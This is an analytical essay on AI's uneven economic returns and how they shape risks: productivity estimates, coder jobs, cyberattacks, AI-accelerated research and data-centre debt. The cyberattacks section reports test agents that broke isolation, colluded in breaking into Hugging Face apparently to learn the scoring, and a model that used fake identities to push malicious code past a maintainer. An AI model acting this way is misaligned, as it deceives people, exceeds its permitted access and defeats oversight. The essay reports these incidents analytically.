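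By the same calculation, a small saving on widespread work can be worth as much as a large one in a single profession, although it is much harder to measure. Copilot saved 2–3% of working time at the UK tax authority, far less than the 30% for coding, but a 3% saving on office tasks worth 20% of national income would also add 0.6%.

The cost saving must be an average over everyone who does the task. If only half of them use AI, the 0.6% falls to 0.3%. It must also allow for checking and errors. Anthropic's estimates of time savings from conversations with Claude leave out the time people spend checking and refining the answers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*.

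The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method for the best-known low estimate of AI's effect. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, that it will save 27% of the labour cost, and that labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks:

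0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The result is a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. The 27% comes from early trials of writing and customer support that used models now several generations old, so a similar calculation today could reasonably use a larger saving.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does use a larger one. It takes the same 19.9% and 57%, but projects a productivity gain of 175.1% from its own experiments with consultants, analysts and managers:

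0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

That is a gain of about 20%, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's. But 175.1% can't be a cost saving, because costs can't fall by more than 100%. Someone who is 175.1% more productive needs 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. A 64% saving gives a gain of about 7%, or about 1.7% if firms also used AI for only 23% of the affected tasks, as Acemoglu assumes. The difference between the two estimates therefore depends less on better models than on how many tasks firms will do with AI, which laboratory trials can't measure.

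The three industries produce about a quarter of private output in Basmajian's figures, so their extra 2.8 percentage points of growth add about 0.7 points to annual private-sector growth. If AI caused all of that increase, the economy would gain roughly as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. Either most of the speed-up has other causes or Acemoglu's estimate is far too low, or both.

### New uses and slow reorganisation

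The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), calls this method of calculation "misleading altogether" and compares AI to international trade. Trade benefits people partly by bringing them goods they couldn't get before, and a calculation of savings on existing goods leaves those benefits out. Similarly, cheaper software could lead people to build programs that nobody would have paid for at the old price.

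Suppose the 30% price cut leads people to buy twice as much software. The extra programs are worth at least the new price to their buyers, but less than the old price, or they would have bought them already. If their average value is halfway between the two prices, each brings a net benefit of 15% of the old price. On work worth 2% of income, that adds 0.3%, a worthwhile addition that raises the total gain from 0.6% to a still modest 0.9%.

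The evidence on extra software is mixed so far. Anthropic found that AI led its engineers to do work they would otherwise have considered impractical, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing*, though the company accepts that its engineers are unusual. The many new apps, by contrast, attracted little extra use. Cowen's objection is strongest for things that people couldn't have had at any price, such as a treatment that scientists discover only because of AI, since no calculation that starts from today's tasks can estimate their value.

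The other main reply to Acemoglu is that returns come late because firms have to reorganise first. Johnston and colleagues compare this to factories' switch from steam to electricity. Many owners replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and left everything else in place, so they gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. Trying new ways of working with agents is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory, so firms may adapt faster this time.

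Anthropic's interviews partly support this, since companies said their most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. PYMNTS cites a Deloitte finding that only 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply transform their core processes or products, so most of the reorganising may still be to come.

But people can use the argument about delay to explain away any disappointing figure, even for a technology that never pays off, so the argument is useful only if it can be tested. If returns are low because firms haven't reorganised, those that have redesigned their work should earn clearly higher returns than similar firms that have only bought subscriptions, and the difference should grow each year. Researchers could test this by giving a group of firms the same AI, offering a random half of them help with redesigning their work, and comparing the two halves' profits two or three years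 later.

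## How uneven returns change the size and specificity of risks

Knowing where AI is useful helps people predict some of its risks fairly well. A model that can write working software can also help someone break into software, and a model that gives mediocre business advice won't put many consultants out of work. But some of the largest risks don't follow this pattern.

### Size and specificity

The *size* of a risk is the harm to expect from it, given its likelihood and severity. If a hospital has a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million to a computer failure, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The *specificity* of a risk is how precisely someone can say what would go wrong, how it would happen, whom it would affect, and what evidence would show it.

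A risk can be large or small whether or not anyone can describe it precisely:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A lawyer pays a fine for citing a case that a model invented | Office emails become longer and duller |
| Large | Thieves use AI to find a flaw in widely used payment software | People leave so many decisions to AI that nobody can correct its mistakes |

The sizes in the right-hand column are little more than guesses, because nobody can estimate an event's probability without first defining the event.

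Detail can make a risk seem more likely than it is. A thief changing one digit in a hotel's web address and reading another guest's booking is easier to picture than "a data leak". But the leak is more likely, because the changed digit is only one way it could happen. A hotel that fixes every flaw it has listed can still lose its guests' data through one it missed.

A specific warning is valuable because people can act on it. The hotel can test for the changed digit right away, and an insurer can set a price for the damage. A hotel warned only that AI might harm its business has nothing in particular to test.

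### An argument from coding's lead

One argument links the size and specificity of AI's risks to its uneven returns:

1. Models are reliable mainly at coding.
2. Some harms occur because a model does something well, such as replacing a worker or finding a security flaw, and these harms require a reliable model.
3. The largest near-term risks of this kind therefore run through software, and people can describe them precisely.

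Language models have produced well-measured gains in customer support and court file review as well as in coding, and software is not always the strongest field in tests of whole assignments. Coding is unusual because agents can do much of the work themselves and retry until the code passes its tests, and because banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on software. Since so many industries depend on it, skill at coding can do more damage than an equally reliable skill at writing press releases.

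The evidence for the third step is uneven. Programmers' work leaves detailed records, so researchers can describe its risks precisely even if larger ones exist elsewhere. If AI-written briefings gradually made a ministry's decisions worse, there would be no record like a commit history to show it.

### Programmers' jobs

If AI replaces workers where it is most capable, programmers should be among the first affected. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) looked for this effect in US employment data on the occupations where programming matters most, such as software development and database administration. These "coders" make up about 3.7% of American workers. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 1% a year afterwards.

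Technology companies had other problems in 2022, including rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in online services. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of them coders, and weak demand forces it to cut 100 jobs. If it cut evenly, it would lose 40 coders, so losing 70 would mean that something had affected coders in particular.

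By this comparison, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared, which amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs over three years. Many people who would have become coders found other work, and AI may have increased demand for workers elsewhere, so Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy.

The method removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole industry, but not of shocks specific to coders, such as a 2022 US tax change that made it more expensive to pay people to develop software. The slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less, so the tax change probably doesn't fully explain it.

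The timing is ambiguous too. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which would make sense if firms needed time to see what AI could do. But a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Crane and Soto suspect that the test could not separate the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI's arrival. About half their results lost statistical significance when they somewhat broadened or narrowed their definition of a coder, though nearly all still pointed to a slowdown. Coders' average pay showed no break in 2022.

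Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to the least exposed. Crane and Soto roughly estimate this as 475,000 jobs. This doesn't confirm the earlier total, which covers coders of all ages rather than young people in many occupations. The 12% is also relative, so growth in the less exposed jobs could account for part of it.

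Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found no effect on the earnings or hours of Danish chatbot users, and Chen and Stratton detected none on employment at firms that adopted agents. These results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who already had jobs, so they could not detect graduates who were never hired, and Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers was imprecise. Crane and Soto's method can detect missing jobs across a whole occupation, but it is worse at showing that AI caused the loss.

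AI has probably slowed the growth of coding jobs, but by how much is very uncertain. Half a million fewer jobs would be about 0.3% of American employment, which is small for the economy but serious for the people affected. The risk is specific enough that researchers can say who is most likely to lose out and which figures to watch.

But the harm may come from what firms expect of AI rather than what it can do. Crane and Soto point out that a firm may stop hiring coders because it expects AI to replace them, especially if hiring and firing are expensive. A graduate could then miss out on a job because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

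The long-run effect on coding jobs also depends on demand for software. If AI lets half as many coders do the same work, but customers respond to lower prices by ordering twice as much, the number of jobs will not change. Crane and Soto think such growth in demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

### Cyberattacks

An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt to break into a computer system worked. Programmers get the same advantage from tests. Attackers also need much less reliability, and can profit from a failure rate that no company would accept in a coding agent. Suppose an attempt costs $20 in AI fees, works once in 1,000 tries, and earns $50,000 when it does. A thousand attempts would cost $20,000 and leave a profit of $30,000 on average.

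So the argument's second step is wrong for harms that someone can attempt cheaply and repeatedly. A tool too unreliable to be useful at work may be reliable enough for crime. Defenders can increase the consequences of failure, for instance by blocking an account after a few suspicious attempts, which becomes more important as attempts get cheaper.

There is good evidence that models can now find real flaws, as curl's creator has reported. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

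Agents can also target the people who check code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model was trying to pressure the maintainer of a real GitHub project into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

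Many projects rely on a human reviewer to keep malicious code out. Reviewers who have too many changes to check may be easier to fool with a false identity or a persuasive message. A company that has AI review its code can reduce their workload, but then an attacker can try to deceive the AI.

These incidents happened in tests by AI developers and a government institute, so they are weak evidence of how much damage criminals do with AI. They are also only partly examples of harm from ability, because the agents needed both the skill to enter another organisation's systems and the bad judgement to do so when they were supposed to be taking a test.

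Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. But attackers can use a flaw the day they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, get it reviewed, release it and persuade users to install it. If AI speeds up only discovery, attackers may gain more at first. Over time, defenders could gain more by checking software before they release it, though nobody has measured well which side benefits more.

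The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) reports that cyber threats were among the AI-related risks to the financial system that the Bank highlighted in July. The route of a cyber attack and the kind of victim can be described fairly specifically, but it is much harder to say which organisation will be hit, when, and how large the loss will be.

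### Faster AI research at Anthropic

AI companies can use their own coding agents to build better models. To find out how much this helps, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It compared the rise in that number since October 2025 with the rise over the previous year and a half:

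| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

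METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the speed of progress, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

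Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially if faster development is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

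The case for lasting acceleration depends on scores from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump rather than lasting acceleration. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training models for those conditions.

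A small difference in wording can also mislead people when the evidence is secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR read the private version and, from one indicator, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate by that figure, but most readers would not have guessed that the speedup was so close to double.

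The distinction matters because a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

### How much faster the researchers must be

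Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress, or 0.5 units a year. To double total progress from 1 unit to 2 while computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to contribute 1.5 units, so researchers have to improve their methods three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds of progress, researchers have to improve them 2.5 times as fast.

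Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of finding better methods = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of the search for methods requires nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work, a range that reflects uncertainty about how much AI has sped up the search. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the multiple today might be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

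These figures are so uncertain that their close agreement is suspicious. Programmers have overestimated their own gains before, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Using the square root also assumes that extra labour can make up fairly well for a shortage of computing power. If AI research worked like the weak-link model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software releases, no amount of extra labour could double progress.

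Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that computing power can't be that strict a limit if extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast. This argument is strong if METR is right about how much of the acceleration came from AI, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that share. Davidson adds that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

The argument from coding's lead applies better to AI research than to cyberattacks. AI research depends on ability and runs through software, and researchers can say which company and which measurements to watch. But any harm from faster research would come from what the resulting models do, or from companies releasing them before anyone has made them safe, and those outcomes are much harder to describe.

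### Debts that need profits

The risk from investment grows if AI turns out to be less useful than people expect. Large technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

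The warning comes from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November. The Bank puts the biggest cloud companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure adds existing debt to commitments such as leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, stresses that it is not a forecast of losses. The companies can presumably honour many of these commitments even if AI disappoints.

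Share prices also look high by some measures and depend heavily on whether technology companies earn the profits investors expect from AI, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). If they don't, their shares and bonds will fall in value, lenders may stop financing new data centres, and builders and chip makers will lose orders.

Coding alone would have trouble supporting this much borrowing at ordinary subscription prices. If every one of the roughly 5.8 million coders in the United States had a $200-a-month subscription, they would pay about $14 billion a year. Interest at 5% on $305 billion would be about $15 billion a year, not counting debt repayment or electricity. The comparison is crude, because many firms spend far more per coder, coders in other countries also pay, and the borrowers have large profits from other businesses. But it suggests that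 investors are counting on much heavier use by coders, large returns outside coding, or both.

The risk that data-centre debt will go bad partly offsets the risk to jobs. If AI can do most office work, many people may lose their jobs, but the data centres will have plenty of customers. Fewer people will lose their jobs if AI remains mainly a coding tool, but more of the debt may go bad. Both problems could happen together, since competition could push prices so low that AI replaces workers without earning its makers much profit.

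The investment risk is large and only moderately specific. Anyone can name the main borrowers and follow their profits and bond prices. It is much harder to say who would suffer most if one of them failed, because the financing is, in the Bank's words, "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. Each company then has a stake in the other's success, and the orders make demand look stronger than it is.

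### Harm from unreliable work

The argument from coding's lead covers only the harm a model does by being good at something, but a model can also do harm by being bad at a task people trust it with. Invented legal citations are an especially specific risk, even though nobody has established how much law firms gain from AI. Anyone can identify the error, the lawyer who missed it and the search that would have revealed it. A wrong entry in a patient's record is a much less specific risk, because it may hurt someone years later or never.

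The size of this kind of risk depends on use as well as reliability:

undetected errors = number of uses × share with an error × share of errors that pass the check

Suppose people use a model for 100,000 documents a year. It makes a mistake in 5% of them, and reviewers miss a fifth of the mistakes, so 1,000 bad documents get through. A better model makes a mistake in only 1% of documents, but people use it for a million documents a year and check them less carefully, missing half the mistakes. The number of bad documents that get through rises to 5,000, even though the model makes mistakes a fifth as often.

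People are unlikely to rely on a model that is usually wrong, so unreliability may do the most harm when a model is right often enough that people trust it, but still wrong too often to justify that trust. Models may now be at this stage for much work in law, medicine and administration.

Undetected errors are a risk in coding too. A security flaw in AI-written code can expose thousands of people at once because every user runs the same code. Since language models are more clearly valuable in coding, people use them to produce more of it, and the risks in software are large partly because of the mistakes in that extra code.

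### Whether strength in coding spreads

Language models that are strong mainly at coding would pose a narrower set of risks only as long as that remained true. If coding agents make AI research much faster, the resulting models could become better at law, medicine and persuasion. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks this is likely to happen soon.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method extends the trend in how much AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. If engineers work twice as fast with AI today, the extra speed is 1. If it doubles every six months, it will be 4 after a year, and engineers will work five times as fast as they would without AI.

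METR's assessment then led the group to shorten its forecasts sharply. Three months earlier, even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would prefer, even working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

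Their case is strongest for AI companies' own research, which avoids the obstacles that hold AI back elsewhere. A hospital has to train its staff and protect its patients before it can use a new model, but an AI company can use one the day it is ready. Researchers can also score many experiments automatically. Even if AI isn't good at contracts or diagnosis at the start, the company can use its skill at coding and experiments to develop models that are. If they are right, slow adoption by law firms would be very weak evidence about how fast models will improve.

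Several of the group's methods give similar dates. If models' skill at choosing promising research keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI already does gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

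However, these methods are not independent, because most of them start from data about Anthropic. The group identifies METR's assessment as the biggest reason for its new forecast. If Anthropic's scores exaggerate its progress, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues published within a week of METR and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

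A company that automates its research may still not get runaway progress, which Davidson treats as a separate question. Better models do more research work, which leads to more discoveries and then to better models, but progress keeps accelerating only if each round produces a larger improvement than the last. Progress could instead level off if experiments need more computing power than the company has, or if some methods only work on larger models than it can afford to train. Davidson finds METR's evidence strong on how soon AI could automate research, but only moderate on whether progress would then keep accelerating.

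In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the AI Futures Project but don't dismiss AI. They expect models to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, called AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which both changed the world.

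Their first reason for doubt is a "growing chasm" between work that is easy to verify and open-ended work. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from well-specified tasks, so it doesn't measure how fast models are improving at choosing a research question or recognising a result that matters. When Kapoor and colleagues asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If automated research mostly produces models that are better at tasks with a right answer, coding's lead will grow, but the gains won't spread very far beyond it.

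Their second reason is that they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than models do. AI might find promising drugs much faster, for example, but somebody still has to test them on patients, which takes years. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as fixed, and want researchers to work out how to shorten them safely.

The rejected papers are weak evidence about models a year from now. METR has found models getting better at some work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests. But if they are improving faster at work that is easier to check, the gap could still be growing. The argument about slow organisations also applies better to hospitals and courts than to an AI company, which has a strong incentive to remove whatever slows its own research.

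If the AI Futures Project is right, AI's risks could become both much larger and less specific. People can already describe how a coding agent might put a flaw into a payment system, but they can't list all the ways an AI that outperforms experts at everything might cause harm, because it would find some that no expert has thought of. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to ensure that such an AI shares human aims, and they call for a pause in development or a much slower pace.

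Kapoor and colleagues also see serious risks, but expect very capable models to be widely available whatever any one company does. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and mistakes and recover from them. A bank that can restore its records within an hour is safer from a criminal with AI, a faulty AI agent and a careless employee. Resilience helps against vague risks because the bank doesn't need to predict which of these will delete its records. It would help less against a harm that nobody could recover from.

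### What would favour each side

The two views lead to different expectations for the next year or two:

| What to watch | Result that would favour the AI Futures Project | Result that would favour Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Keeps rising well above twice the old rate | Levels off as experiments run short of computing power |
| Open-ended research by agents | Expert reviewers accept it about as often as people's | Reviewers keep rejecting it while test scores rise |
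| Fields where work is hard to mark | Improve soon after coding does | Fall further behind coding |
| Research staff | A company makes major advances with hardly any human researchers | Companies still depend on researchers' judgement |

The pace of progress could give the earliest answer. One version of the AI Futures Project's calculation assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The extra speed would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor over the next six months, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. Two points are a very poor basis for a trend, but a figure still near 1.7 in May 2027 would be a reason to doubt the earliest forecasts.

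AI's contribution could be improving rapidly even if the pace stayed at 1.7. Cotra points out that as ideas get harder to find, researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep up the faster pace. An assessor would therefore need to measure AI's contribution separately from the pace.

The second and third rows are better tests of whether strength in coding spreads. Reviewers should judge human and agent research blind, since experts often reject each other's papers too. They should judge a fixed set of legal memos, lesson plans and policy advice the same way, with new models tested every few months. If scores on that set began to rise faster soon after AI research sped up, that would be good evidence that strength in coding was spreading to other kinds of work.

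Both groups could also be largely right. AI might automate most AI research in 2027 while hospitals, courts and ministries take another ten years to change how they work. Someone looking only at those institutions would see little sign of danger, so assessing the first two rows requires outsiders with access to unreleased models. METR's assessment shows that a company can grant such access while keeping most of the findings from the public.
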